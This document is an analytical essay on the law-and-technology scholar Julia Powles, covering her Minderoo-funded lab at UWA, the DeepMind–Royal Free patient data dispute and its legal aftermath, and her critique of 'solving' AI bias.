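# Julia Powles on technology companies, AI ethics and the law, and the lab she founded

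## Julia Powles and the founding of the lab

Julia Powles is a scholar of law and technology who writes about how large technology companies obtain data, shape the rules that apply to them and avoid answering to the public. From 2020 to 2025 she directed a research centre at the University of Western Australia (UWA) in Perth, first called the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab and later the UWA Tech & Policy Lab. She now works at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Much of her best-known writing is about Google, most notably a study of how its AI company DeepMind obtained the records of London hospital patients. She has also attacked the idea that companies can settle the ethics of artificial intelligence among themselves.

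She trained first as a scientist. Her UCLA School of Law profile, *Julia Powles*, lists an honours degree in science from the Australian National University (2004), degrees in law and science from UWA (2006), a postgraduate law degree from Oxford (2009) and a doctorate in law from Cambridge (2015). The earliest publication it lists is a 2006 paper on how a leaf's pores behave after the leaf is cut from the plant. After law school she clerked for a federal judge in Australia, then worked at the law firm MinterEllison and at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. She was also a contributing editor and policy fellow at the Guardian, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022), and held academic posts at Cambridge, New York University and Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology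 campus in New York. Much of her early academic writing was on patent law. She also wrote with computer scientists about how to build cloud systems that comply with data protection rules, so she knew some of the engineering before she challenged DeepMind's contracts.

Powles developed her main arguments before she founded the lab, and most of the works that later sections examine are older than it. She and the journalist Hal Hodson published "Google DeepMind and Healthcare in an Age of Algorithms" in 2017 and a response to DeepMind in 2018. Her essay with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on "solving" AI bias also came out in 2018. "Urbanism Under Google" (2019), written with the law professor Ellen Goodman, is about a district that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned for Toronto. Only "The Corporate Culpability of Big Tech" (2023) and "Resisting Technological Inevitability" (2024),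 an article with Anna Zenz on Google's delivery drones, date from her years as director.

### The lab and its network

Powles joined UWA in 2019 through a vice-chancellor's recruitment scheme. On 14 August 2020 the university announced the lab in *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020). The Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, provided A$4.8 million. The lab was part of the UWA Law School, and its stated aim was to develop ways of governing technology that suited countries that import most of it, such as Australia and its Indian Ocean neighbours. The plan included a core team in Perth, doctoral scholarships and a fund for researchers elsewhere. In the first three outside projects, Kimberlee Weatherall at the University of Sydney would study private law remedies, Will Bateman at the Australian National University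 would study public law protections, and the Australian Academy of Science would study data in professional sport.

The UWA lab in Perth was one of five sites in Minderoo's Tech Impact Network. Minderoo put A$20 million in initial grants into the network, according to Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*, so the lab's share was nearly a quarter. Cambridge, New York University and UCLA each gained a centre or initiative under the Minderoo name. UCLA received US$2.9 million, according to MyNewsLA's *UCLA Receives $2.9 Million for Initiative on Technology and Power* (2020). Oxford received a fund for small experimental grants within its new Institute for Ethics in AI.

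All five shared three themes: tackling lawlessness, empowering workers, and reimagining technology with the public in mind. UWA led on lawlessness, the lab's word for the lack of laws and institutions able to govern technology companies effectively. The clearest explanation of the workers' theme is in *How the "Future Says_" Initiative is Working to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, a RESET article about another Minderoo-funded project with the same three headings. It describes the goal as reducing the dangerous, precarious and invisible work on which the technology supply chain depends. On reimagining technology, Powles spoke at the launch about designing "the pro-public technologies we deserve" to replace those the monopolies supply.

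Powles's partner in the lab, Jacqueline Alderson, is a professor of biomechanics, the study of how forces act on the moving body. She had spent more than two decades working on motion capture, wearable sensors and machine learning for sport and health. After Powles set up a research group on technology and the public interest at UWA, colleagues in law and science insisted that she meet Alderson. The university's *Tackling worldwide challenges in digital technology* (2021) traces the lab to their first conversation, about resisting the approaches of the biggest companies and building alternatives. Alderson had reason to care because she had built a large archive of sports motion-capture data that technology companies wanted. She began as the lab's Tech Director, and by August 2021 the university was calling her co-director of a team of 16, which included doctoral students from her biomechanics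 group. By then two of the lab's flagship projects were about sport, Alderson's field, which Powles had hardly written about.

### Minderoo as former employer and donor

Powles also worked for Minderoo, which funded the lab. In 2019 she was the first chief executive of its Frontier Technology programme, which had a portfolio of A$25 million, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' profile, *Julia Powles*. The programme included and paid for the Tech Impact Network, and the lab she directed was one of the five centres that received the money. The University of Oxford called her the network's "architect" in *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*, and the institute's profile says she founded and led it from 2020 to 2023 alongside her work at the lab.

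The university did not mention the Minderoo post when it announced the lab. Its career record for her, *Julia Powles*, also omits the post, though it is detailed enough to include a 2019 innovation fellowship. The directors' institute publishes the post, but a reader of the launch announcement would have had no reason to suspect an earlier tie between the donor and the director. None of the launch announcements identifies who at Minderoo approved the UWA grant or states whether Powles had any part in the decision. Without that information, the overlap is a reason for disclosure but not proof of impropriety.

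The UWA Tech & Policy Lab describes the Minderoo money as "independent gift funding" and commits to keeping its researchers free from external influence. A gift normally gives a funder fewer rights over the work than a research contract would, and Powles held a university post, not a foundation one, while she directed the lab. These safeguards offer some protection, but the lab's page doesn't include the terms of the gift, which would make its independence easier for outsiders to test. *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020), from the Charles Koch Foundation, linked to the full agreement behind a US$4 million grant for a new technology law institute.

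Powles objects to companies choosing their own overseers and being able to dismiss them, as a later section discusses. Part of her objection also applies to the Minderoo Foundation, which chose which critics of the technology industry to support and could stop supporting them. This matters even if Minderoo never interfered, because researchers who depend on a single donor can usually guess what would disappoint it.

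Minderoo also took sides in the disputes that the lab studied. Its Frontier Technology programme aimed "to dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society", according to *Building a digital ecology that empowers people* (2022), a chapter of the foundation's annual report. The programme's staff had used shareholder activism against technology companies, planned to campaign for whistleblower protections, and had helped a group of small Australian publishers bargain collectively with Google. Any pressure from Minderoo would therefore have pushed the lab to judge technology companies more harshly.

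Minderoo's funding of the lab differs from a company choosing its own overseer. A company-chosen overseer is suspect because it oversees the company that chose it, and because the company can point to it when regulators or the public ask questions. The lab did not study Minderoo or give it an endorsement to show others. Research on technology companies needs funding from somewhere, and in remarks that Social TV carried, Fiona David, then Minderoo's research chair, gave "a massive problem of industry capture" in existing work as the reason for the network. If she was right, money from outside the industry is an improvement even when the donor has opinions. Influence over the agenda also seems to have run largely from Powles to the foundation, since she designed the network whose themes the lab adopted. The launch announcements at UWA and Oxford quote her in nearly the same words about companies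 operating in "a state of exception".

The reply refutes the charge that the lab resembled a company's ethics board. It is a weaker answer to the conflict of interest, because the more Powles shaped Minderoo's programme, the more it matters who decided that her own lab should benefit from it. The reply also doesn't address the donor's power to stop paying.

### The change of name

Minderoo made its gifts to the lab in 2020 and 2021. The sister centre at Cambridge, on whose advisory board Powles sat, called her director of the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab in its report for the year to March 2022. The university was using the new name by 31 August 2023, in *Funding boost to help develop ethical frameworks for tech innovation* (2023), so the name changed between those dates. The lab now calls itself the "successor entity" to the Minderoo lab and says that neither it nor its researchers have any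 ongoing affiliation with the foundation.

It gives no reason. The most likely explanation is that the lab dropped the Minderoo name when Minderoo's funding ended. The Cambridge centre, which Minderoo still supports, has kept the name. The network as a whole may also have run for less time than its founders intended. The launch announcements described a five-year programme of research and reform, whereas Powles's profile at the directors' institute describes a three-year alliance and omits Oxford. This is suggestive at most, because the work may have been planned for five years and funded for three.

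The lab started with Minderoo's money but survived the end of the gifts. The August 2023 announcement concerned a grant of A$494,220 from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade to a consortium that the lab led with IT for Change, a think tank in Bangalore. In November 2023 UWA made the lab a University Strategic Research Centre, and the lab has since said that its team numbers 20, including affiliates.

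### After 2025

In *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025), the UCLA School of Law announced on 27 May that Powles was the institute's new executive director. The law and engineering schools jointly run the institute, which the Charles Koch Foundation's grant helped to launch five years before she arrived. Powles said she wanted to build a "Southern Californian counterweight in tech policy". She also leads on technology policy for DataX, a university-wide data science initiative.

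It is unclear who runs the Perth lab now. UWA's record of Powles's career says her directorship ended in 2025, but in July 2026 the lab's web page still listed her and Alderson as its leaders. If the page is out of date about Powles, it is poor evidence that Alderson still leads the lab. The most recent dated work on the page, the Australia–India project, was due to finish in 2025, so it is also unclear whether the lab is still active. Powles keeps an honorary position in UWA's Graduate School of Education.

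Minderoo has continued to fund AI work, a growing share of it close to government. In its own list, *Artificial Intelligence*, the later work begins in 2023, when the foundation became the main funder of a University of Technology Sydney programme that teaches company directors to govern AI. In 2024 it backed the university's work on Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. That support is in tension with Powles's distrust of voluntary measures, though Minderoo presents the standard as a step towards enforceable regulation. In 2025 it began a three-year project on AI regulation with partners in the United Kingdom, supported the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and set up SafeAI, an initiative that commissions opinion surveys and brings experts together with ministers.

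SafeAI's largest event so far shows how much the foundation's interests have changed. On 14 May 2026 Minderoo brought experts together with the deputy prime minister and two other ministers at Parliament House in Canberra. Some of the priorities in the resulting *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) would have suited the lab of 2020, such as privacy reform and a right for Australians to sue platforms that breach their duties. Others were to attract data centres and build an Australian AI testing industry, and the report's subtitle presents unlocking adoption as an aim. The attendance list includes Minderoo's Head of Existential Threats, but neither Powles nor anyone from UWA. Two months later the foundation gave the Cambridge centre a further £3 million over three years for a partnership to help businesses through the AI transition, as the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership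 announced in *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026).

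## The DeepMind–Royal Free case, patient data and corporate power

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients without telling them. The trust wanted a phone app that would warn clinicians when a patient's kidneys were failing. Powles and Hodson argued that the transfer had no proper legal basis for most of the patients, and that it gave Google a commercial advantage the public had never agreed to. The UK regulator later ruled against the trust, but on narrower grounds than Powles and Hodson's.

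### The deal

The app, Streams, was for detecting acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. A blood test for creatinine can reveal it, and the NHS already had a standard formula for reading the results. Streams used no machine learning and was designed to apply that formula, send an alert to a clinician's phone and show the patient's history with it.

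Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, trace the project to July 2015, when Royal Free clinicians approached DeepMind. On 29 September, Royal Free and Google UK signed an eight-page information sharing agreement. It covered five years of blood tests, admissions and discharges, and diagnoses with no obvious link to the kidneys, such as broken bones. In *Prismall v Google*, appeal judges Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) date the first transfer to October 2015 and describe a live feed that ran until September 2017, but Powles and Hodson date the first flow to 18 November 2015. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, DeepMind began processing records for safety tests on 18 November, which may explain the difference.

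DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016 without saying how many records it held or what they contained. Hodson revealed the scale in New Scientist on 29 April, seven months after the parties had signed their agreement. He and Powles later wrote of "millions" of patients, but the only number they cited, 1.6 million, was Royal Free's count for a single year. The regulator later put the total for the dataset at about 1.6 million.

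The contract also allowed Google to build tools that went well beyond kidney alerts, for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and no clause ruled out artificial intelligence. In October 2015 Google and DeepMind applied for ethics approval to use machine learning to predict AKI and general deterioration, and received it on 10 November. Google said in evidence in the Prismall case that this was part of a wider project, Patient Rescue, which DeepMind did not pursue. A non-binding memorandum of January 2016 described future work on predicting deaths and readmissions and on managing beds. In public, both parties said the data was for the care of kidney patients.

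Powles and Hodson worked from the contract, the memorandum, replies to freedom of information requests, letters, and public statements such as the speeches of DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. These could show what the parties had agreed and what they had told the public, but not what DeepMind did with the records on its servers, which the authors did not claim to know. Their study covers only July 2015 to October 2016. Royal Free and DeepMind replaced the contract on 10 November 2016, four days before the authors submitted the article, so its account of the terms was already out of date when it appeared in March 2017. The new contract does not affect the article's main question of whether the first year had been lawful.

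### DeepMind's complaint to the journal

On 15 May 2017 six DeepMind staff and advisers, led by the company's clinical lead Dominic King, complained to the journal, *Health and Technology*. They listed 37 alleged factual errors and unsupported statements, plus ten points about the journal's guidelines. One of the ten was that only 28 of the article's 102 references were to peer-reviewed or academic work. The editor, Kun (2018), printed the complaint in full in *Editorial DeepMind* and invited the authors to answer it. He rejected the points about guidelines, saying that guidelines are not strict rules and that credible evidence also exists outside peer-reviewed journals. He did not rule on the 37 alleged errors.

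Most of those items are disagreements about interpretation, as Powles and Hodson (2018) pointed out in *Response to DeepMind*, which replied to each one. They made concessions on two. They had written that DeepMind lacked health expertise, although it had hired doctors, and they accepted that they could have chosen a better word. They had also written that DeepMind needed to register Streams with the medicines regulator before testing it in the hospital, but the regulator later told them that testing required no registration. Neither point affects the legal argument, to which DeepMind raised more serious objections.

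### Who was receiving direct care?

UK rules let a hospital share a patient's record without asking when the purpose is direct care, meaning the care of an identified individual. A surgeon can pass notes to a nurse because the patient would expect it, and the rules treat that expectation as implied consent. Powles and Hodson reasoned from there:

1. Implied consent covers direct care, and other uses of identifiable records need a different basis.
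2. Streams offered direct care only to patients whom clinicians were monitoring or treating for AKI.
3. The data covered everyone admitted over five years, including people who had never had the blood test, had not returned or had died.
4. For most patients, therefore, Royal Free needed either explicit consent or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which permits some uses of confidential records without consent. It had neither.

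They estimated how many people "most" might be from Royal Free's statement that AKI affects "more than one in six in-patients". Out of 600 in-patients, at least 100 would have AKI and up to 500 would not. By their argument, those without it had no direct care relationship that could justify sending their records to DeepMind.

The one-sixth figure is a rough guide and could be too high or too low. The dataset included people who were in it only because their GP had sent a blood sample to a Royal Free laboratory. They are generally healthier than in-patients, so the true share with AKI was probably below a sixth. But Streams also monitored people who turned out to be well. If checking someone's creatinine counts as direct care, the relevant group is everyone who had the test, which DeepMind described as one of the most common in a hospital. Powles and Hodson called the figure "very unclear"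 when they introduced it, but their summary of the case dropped this caveat and said that the app could help treat only one sixth of patients.

DeepMind's main reply was that nobody can predict who will develop AKI. A fit 25-year-old with appendicitis or an 80-year-old with a broken hip can get it, and the doctor treating either one needs the patient's medical history. Hospital record systems hold every patient's history for this reason, and outside companies often host them. Powles and Hodson answered that Streams was an alert app, not a record system, and that the same reasoning would entitle any app developer to the records of the whole NHS. They thought the hospital should keep the records until a clinical need arises.

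The authors had suggested a narrower design, in which Streams would fetch a patient's history only once that patient had the blood test. DeepMind called this clinically unsafe and said that Royal Free's kidney specialists had asked for five years of data on everyone. The authors replied that they were testing the deal against the law, not clinical opinion. Their reply was incomplete, because the law requires the processing to be necessary, and that depends partly on whether the narrower design would have worked safely. DeepMind gave little explanation of why it would have been unsafe.

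The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Powles and Hodson accepted that DeepMind's defence would be "true and valid" if the company had processed only creatinine tests. They were content with checking everybody's blood for signs of kidney injury but objected to sending DeepMind everybody's diagnoses and records of hospital visits as well.

DeepMind also argued that direct care is a relationship between a clinician and a patient, so a contractor doesn't need one of its own. This is a fair correction to the article's repeated question of whether patients were in a direct care relationship with the company. But it doesn't justify the transfer, because if DeepMind was only the hospital's contractor, Royal Free still had to show that it was sending each record for that patient's care.

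### Controller or processor

Under data protection law, a data controller decides why and how personal data are used and carries most of the legal duties, while a data processor acts on the controller's behalf. The contract named Royal Free as controller and DeepMind as processor, but Powles and Hodson argued that this was not decisive, because legal status depends on what each party actually does. DeepMind structured the data, designed the displays and had skills that Royal Free could not match. Powles and Hodson compared it to a firm that tracks hired cars, an example from the regulator's guidance. The rental company sets the aim of recovering its cars, but the tracking firm uses its own secret methods to choose and analyse the data, so it is more than a processor. They concluded that DeepMind was "arguably" a joint controller.

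DeepMind replied that a processor may decide technical matters, such as how to store data, as long as the controller decides what the data are for. It also quoted a clause in the 2015 contract that required it to follow Royal Free's instructions and to use the data only for the agreed services. Other clauses limited access to staff appointed by DeepMind and Google UK, and required the data to stay inside the European Economic Area.

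The instruction clause is a real problem for the article, which had found no written evidence that DeepMind would act only on instructions. Powles and Hodson made a better argument in their rejoinder. They had asked Royal Free for the instructions it had sent to DeepMind, and the hospital could produce only the original contract. A duty to follow instructions does little to restrain a company if the customer never issues any and the agreed services are this broad.

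### The one-way mirror and the value of the data

In the article's wider argument about power, Powles and Hodson compared the public's position to being questioned through a one-way mirror, because Google can see us but we cannot see it. Freedom of information law applied to Royal Free, a public body, but not to Google, so Powles and Hodson could learn about the deal only where the company dealt with public institutions. DeepMind objected that Royal Free had a contractual right to audit it and that the regulator could investigate. Both are real checks, but neither lets a patient or an outside researcher look for themselves. Powles and Hodson wrote that DeepMind and Royal Free had both rebuffed their requests for an audit.

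Powles and Hodson also asked what the public received for data that only the public could produce. Their clearest example was a separate research project, in which Moorfields Eye Hospital gave DeepMind one million anonymised eye scans and DeepMind would keep the algorithms it trained on them. They proposed that the NHS should bargain for something in return, such as a stake in the resulting products or the right to use them free or at a discount. DeepMind replied that it had not acquired ownership of any data. That does not address their concern, because a company can profit from what it learns from data without owning the data.

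Their third concern was competition. The first company to get access to a public dataset can build its tools and connections early, leaving rivals less reason to repeat the work. The authors likened this to a network of gas pipes or electricity cables, which a competitor could duplicate but rarely would. DeepMind pointed out that IBM, Microsoft, GE and Siemens had been selling health technology for decades. The authors replied that they meant an advantage with these particular datasets. They had only thin evidence that this advantage was already deterring rivals, reporting "anecdotally" that startups were avoiding areas where DeepMind worked.

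### The regulator's ruling

In the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), a press release of 3 July, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, announced that Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) sets out the details. Royal Free had not told patients enough and had not shown a valid legal condition for the processing. The ICO considered 1.6 million records neither necessary nor proportionate for the tests, and the contract too weak to keep the data to a minimum. Royal Free had also started without a privacy impact assessment. (The firm later acted for the patient who sued Google.)

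The ICO could have fined Royal Free up to £500,000 but did not. It asked the hospital to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an outside audit.

The ICO's decision favoured Powles and Hodson, but its reasoning only partly matched theirs. The ICO examined the testing of Streams before the app went live and held that testing an app is not direct care. Powles and Hodson had argued that most patients would never need the app, an objection that applies equally once it is in use. The ICO disagreed with them about DeepMind's status and treated the company as a data processor. Powles and Hodson complained that the regulator had accepted this label without giving evidence for it.

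*ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, by another law firm, A&O Shearman, calls DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring", because most of the same breaches would have occurred if Royal Free had built and tested the app itself. This is right about the lack of notice and the misuse of implied consent, but less persuasive about the weak contract, a problem that arises only when a hospital brings in an outside organisation. Still, it suggests that the strongest findings in the case concern a public hospital's handling of its patients' records, and that the argument about corporate power needs other evidence.

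DeepMind accepted part of the criticism on the day of the ruling. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data, should have publicised the work from the start and could have signed a much more detailed contract. They also admitted treating Streams as technology for clinicians rather than as something accountable to patients. Seven weeks earlier, King had told the journal that the article's description of "secretive deals" was wholly inaccurate. Later that July, his team sent the journal another letter defending the company.

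Linklaters, the law firm that carried out the audit, concluded in 2018 that the hospital's use of Streams was lawful. Its test for confidentiality was whether the use would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. Fiona Caldicott, whose role as National Data Guardian was to advise the health system on confidentiality, rejected that test in a letter to the ICO and said the test should be patients' reasonable expectations (National Data Guardian, 2018). She also came closer than the ICO to Powles and Hodson's broader point by questioning whether so much data was proportionate even for running the app, since it would benefit "disproportionately few patients".

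The ICO closed the matter in July 2019. According to Royal Free London, it had "no further outstanding concerns regarding the current processing" of data in Streams. This covered only current processing, and the ICO did not withdraw its finding about 2015 and 2016. But it let a live version of Streams continue, which leaves the paper's broadest claim about direct care without a ruling in its favour.

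### Whether Streams helped patients

Streams went into use at the Royal Free Hospital in early 2017, and nurses reported that it saved them up to two hours a day. Its effect on patients is less clear. In 2019, Alistair Connell and colleagues, including DeepMind staff, published an evaluation of emergency patients with acute kidney injury (AKI). It compared patients before the launch (May 2016 to January 2017) with those after it (May to September 2017), and with patients at a hospital without the app. Staff recognised AKI faster with Streams, but there was no step change in survival or in the main outcome, recovery of kidney function. The trend in recovery improved at the Royal Free (odds ratio 1.04), but the difference from the comparison hospital was not statistically significant.

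The evaluation tested the app together with a new specialist response team and care protocol, so even the faster recognition may not be due to the software alone. This weakens the argument that the benefit to patients justified moving so much data so quickly, though whether the transfer was lawful is a separate question.

### What the court decided in Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. English procedure allows one person to sue for a class only if every member has the same interest in the claim. Both sides accepted that each member therefore needed a realistic prospect of winning.

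Because the patients' circumstances differed, the courts had to consider the weakest claimant who could belong to the class. This hypothetical patient went to hospital once about nothing sensitive, left a record with little or no medical detail, suffered no distress, and had already made the same information public. The High Court found that such a person had no realistic prospect of success and struck out the whole claim in May 2023. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 11 December 2024, adding that class claims of this kind will always be very difficult to bring.

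The appeal judges did not rule that the transfer was lawful. Both sides accepted that individual patients might sue and win, provided they were not out of time. The judges also declined to define the limits of direct care. The High Court had found that "some, but by no means all" of the disputed use fell within direct care, and that was enough to decide the appeal. They also left open how much data DeepMind had used in its tests. Google's witness said it had used the records of 200 to 300 patients, while Prismall's lawyers argued that it had used all 1.6 million.

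The outcome supports Powles and Hodson's complaint that the public has few ways to hold a technology company to account. Under this procedure, if even one class member's claim is trivial, the claim can fail for everyone, and this becomes more likely as a transfer affects more people. Patients can still sue Google separately, but few would do so when the damages may be very small.

### Google's withdrawal and the warning about monopoly

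News came in November 2018 that Streams and its team would move from DeepMind to Google Health UK. DeepMind had promised that Royal Free's data would never be linked with Google "accounts, products or services". The move made the app a Google product, though it is not evidence that anyone linked patient records to Google accounts. Royal Free signed new agreements to cover the move in September 2019. Powles and Hodson had warned that a public assurance is worth little without a binding contract, and the company reorganised within three years of giving this one.

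Events have given less support to their fear of monopoly. Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect acute kidney injury in about November 2019, two months after signing with Google Health. Google announced the app's withdrawal in 2021, and the hospital had stopped using it completely by 31 January 2023. Google had five years of patient records and a head start of several years, but it did not gain a lasting position even in the hospital where it began.

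Powles and Hodson had presented the monopoly as a danger if regulators failed to act, "not as a prediction". Regulators did act, so the withdrawal of Streams does not strictly refute them. But the ICO's demands concerned privacy and consent, and its undertaking did not limit Google's market position. Streams probably did not end because of the competition policy that Powles and Hodson had called for. The episode therefore counts against their claim that early access to data tends to entrench a company, at least for an app that ran on a formula the NHS had published. It is weaker evidence about projects like the one at Moorfields, where DeepMind used the data to train algorithms that it kept.

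## Two criticisms of AI ethics, on fixing bias and on voluntary oversight

In December 2018 Powles and Helen Nissenbaum published "The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence". Their target was computational fairness, the attempt to define and reduce bias in automated decisions by mathematical measures. A researcher in this field might compare how often a hiring program rejects equally qualified men and women, then adjust the program until the rates match. Powles and Nissenbaum accepted that the bias was real, but they had three objections to making its removal the main ethical task:

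1. Treating bias as a computational problem hides its social causes.
2. Success can do harm, because a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone is a better surveillance tool.
3. The effort crowds out the question of whether anyone should build the system at all.

Nissenbaum was not hostile to research on bias. In 1996 she and Batya Friedman wrote "Bias in Computer Systems", which fairness researchers still cite. Powles had already made much of the argument in a May 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, complaining that people who study bias adopt a "narrow computational idea" of fairness and lose the space for "resisting and refusing these systems".

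### How admitting bias can help a technology spread

The inevitability narrative is the claim, or more often the unstated assumption, that a technology will spread whatever the public decides. A company can strengthen this narrative by admitting that its product is biased. The company describes the bias as a defect, which implies that a version without the defect ought to exist. Discussion then moves to how to build that version, which usually takes more data and the company's own engineers. Critics who join the effort help improve the product. Everyone discusses when the system will be good enough, although nobody outside the company agreed that it should exist.

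In the Carnegie Council talk, Powles admitted that she had contributed to the narrative herself. To interest an editor, she would write that algorithms were already deciding who got jobs, when the tools were often crude statistics. She said that such stories about these tools "help make them inevitable".

### Does the language of bias hide its causes?

The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, gives a fuller version of the essay's first objection. He finds that AI researchers use "bias" for two kinds of result, inaccurate ones and undesirable ones. Better data can correct an inaccurate result. But an image search that returns mostly men for a job that mostly men do is accurate, so there is no error to correct. Calling it undesirable requires a view of what society should look like, which the word "bias" does not include. Zajko argues that in Canada an algorithm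 could stop an employer from rejecting an Indigenous applicant out of prejudice, but could do nothing about inferior schools and health care or the loss of land, which he thinks matter far more.

US lenders, for example, have tested their models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about these tests. At one institution, staff compare the default rates that a model predicts for Black and white borrowers with each group's past default rates. If the model does not widen the historical gap, they consider the risk of discrimination low. The test takes that gap as given, whether it came from differences in wealth, in the loans people were offered, or something else.

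The best reply to the essay comes from Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), a group of computer scientists and other scholars who share many of its worries. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, they cite it among the works calling for attention to the roots of injustice, and reject the idea that technology alone can solve injustice. They argue that formal work can still help reformers, partly because designers must state what they are measuring when they write a program. For example, courts in the United States use "risk assessment" tools to help decide whom to release before trial. The legal question is whether the defendant will flee or commit violence, but many of the tools predict whether the person will miss a hearing, which often happens because of a lack of transport or confusion about the date. Because the designers had to write down what the tool predicts, opponents can point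 to the mismatch.

This reply shows that mathematics need not hide social causes, but not that it usually reveals them. The lender's test and the court's tool are equally explicit, but a coalition of more than a hundred civil rights organisations opposed the court's tool or raised serious concerns about it. Formal work seems to expose a political choice mainly when people outside the institution can see it and have a reason to object.

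### When a more accurate system does more harm

The essay's face recognition example is based on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that audited commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs did markedly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported that they had improved their systems. In her talk, Powles called this kind of solution "rather perverse", because it makes it easier for watchers to monitor people they are likely to treat unfairly.

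Abebe and colleagues credit Nabil Hassein with making the argument earlier, in 2017, when he distinguished making face recognition equally accurate across races from restricting its use by the police. They also quote the criminologist Kevin Haggerty, who noticed the same problem in debates about security cameras. Campaigners had argued that the cameras did not work, which left them with little to say if the cameras improved. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) goes furthest, rejecting even "fairer surveillance" on the ground that the people who build face recognition are not the people it governs.

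Two things weaken the example. *Gender Shades* tested programs that classify faces by gender, not ones that identify a person in a crowd, so fixing them did not directly give the police a better tool. An inaccurate system also does harm if the police use it anyway. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face recognition program wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A more accurate program would have been better for someone in his position, even if using no program would have been better still.

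So the objection depends on what would happen if the system were not fixed. If poor accuracy might lead a city to reject it, fixing it removes a reason to do so. If the city will use it anyway, fixing it may spare some people a wrongful arrest. Powles and Nissenbaum would say that this second case assumes the system is inevitable, and sometimes they would be right. But a defendant's lawyer has to act before that wider argument is settled.

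The *Gender Shades* audit also helped people who wanted bans. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, found that many organisations referred to it when they suspended the sale or use of face recognition. This complicates the essay's argument, because the same measurement of bias prompted some companies to repair their products and gave others a reason to stop selling or using them.

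### Is bias work a diversion or only not enough?

Removing bias is not enough. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that repairs did not address any harm that came from the system's existence. For example, an unbiased surveillance program still watches people. Almost nobody in the debate denies this, and most people who work on fairness do not either.

The claim that bias work *diverts* attention is stronger, since it means that people would have paid more attention to whether to build a system if they had spent less effort on making it fair. Supporting it requires a comparison. One could compare how often similar organisations with and without fairness programmes cancelled projects, or check whether legislators dropped proposed bans after companies promised repairs. A shift in research funding from social causes to computational fairness would also be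 evidence. The essay offered a plausible mechanism but no such comparison, and later research has provided only indirect evidence.

Some of that evidence favours Powles and Nissenbaum. Chappidi and Singh (2026) report in *To Build or Not to Build?* that few of the guides and checklists for responsible AI treat abandoning a project as an acceptable outcome. They cite earlier research finding that most such toolkits assume the decision to build has already been made. They also mention HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the software. A campaign against automated hiring could reasonably regard that as a diversion, though nobody knows whether HireVue would otherwise have withdrawn the product.

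Other evidence points the opposite way. Chappidi and Singh identified 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions to abandon them, and 41 of those decisions involved bias or discrimination. The database collects controversies, so these proportions are higher than they would be for AI projects in general. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners about 17 projects that the practitioners' organisations had abandoned, or should have. Ethical concerns played a part in only three, and technical difficulties were much more common. But the 41 cases refute any claim that attention to bias always protects a system from being abandoned. Timing is a greater problem, since 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners gave them up.

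The clearest recent example is Amsterdam, which wanted a program to pick out welfare applications for investigation and set out to follow best practice on fairness. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, officials found bias in testing and revised the model, then found bias again, including against women, when they tried it on real applicants. The city scrapped the program, and its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's list of public algorithms, gives September 2023 as the end date. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, took the failure as a reason to ask whether such programs can ever be fair. Here bias testing led people back to the question that the essay expected it to crowd out, but only after the city had spent a great deal of time and money and had run the program on live applications.

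Fairness research can also provide an argument for refusing to build a system in the first place. Abebe and colleagues call this role "rebuttal", and their main example is a mathematical result about risk scores. Suppose a score sorts defendants into high and low risk, and in every group 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people are later rearrested. The score then means the same thing for everyone, a property called calibration.

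| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Not rearrested | 50 | 70 |
| Not rearrested but labelled high risk | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

An innocent member of group A is about four times as likely as one of group B to get the high-risk label. No calibrated score can remove every such gap while the groups' rearrest rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. Campaigners can use this result to argue that a court should not score defendants at all. But it also creates a difficulty for them, because it applies equally to a judge who estimates the same probabilities without a computer.

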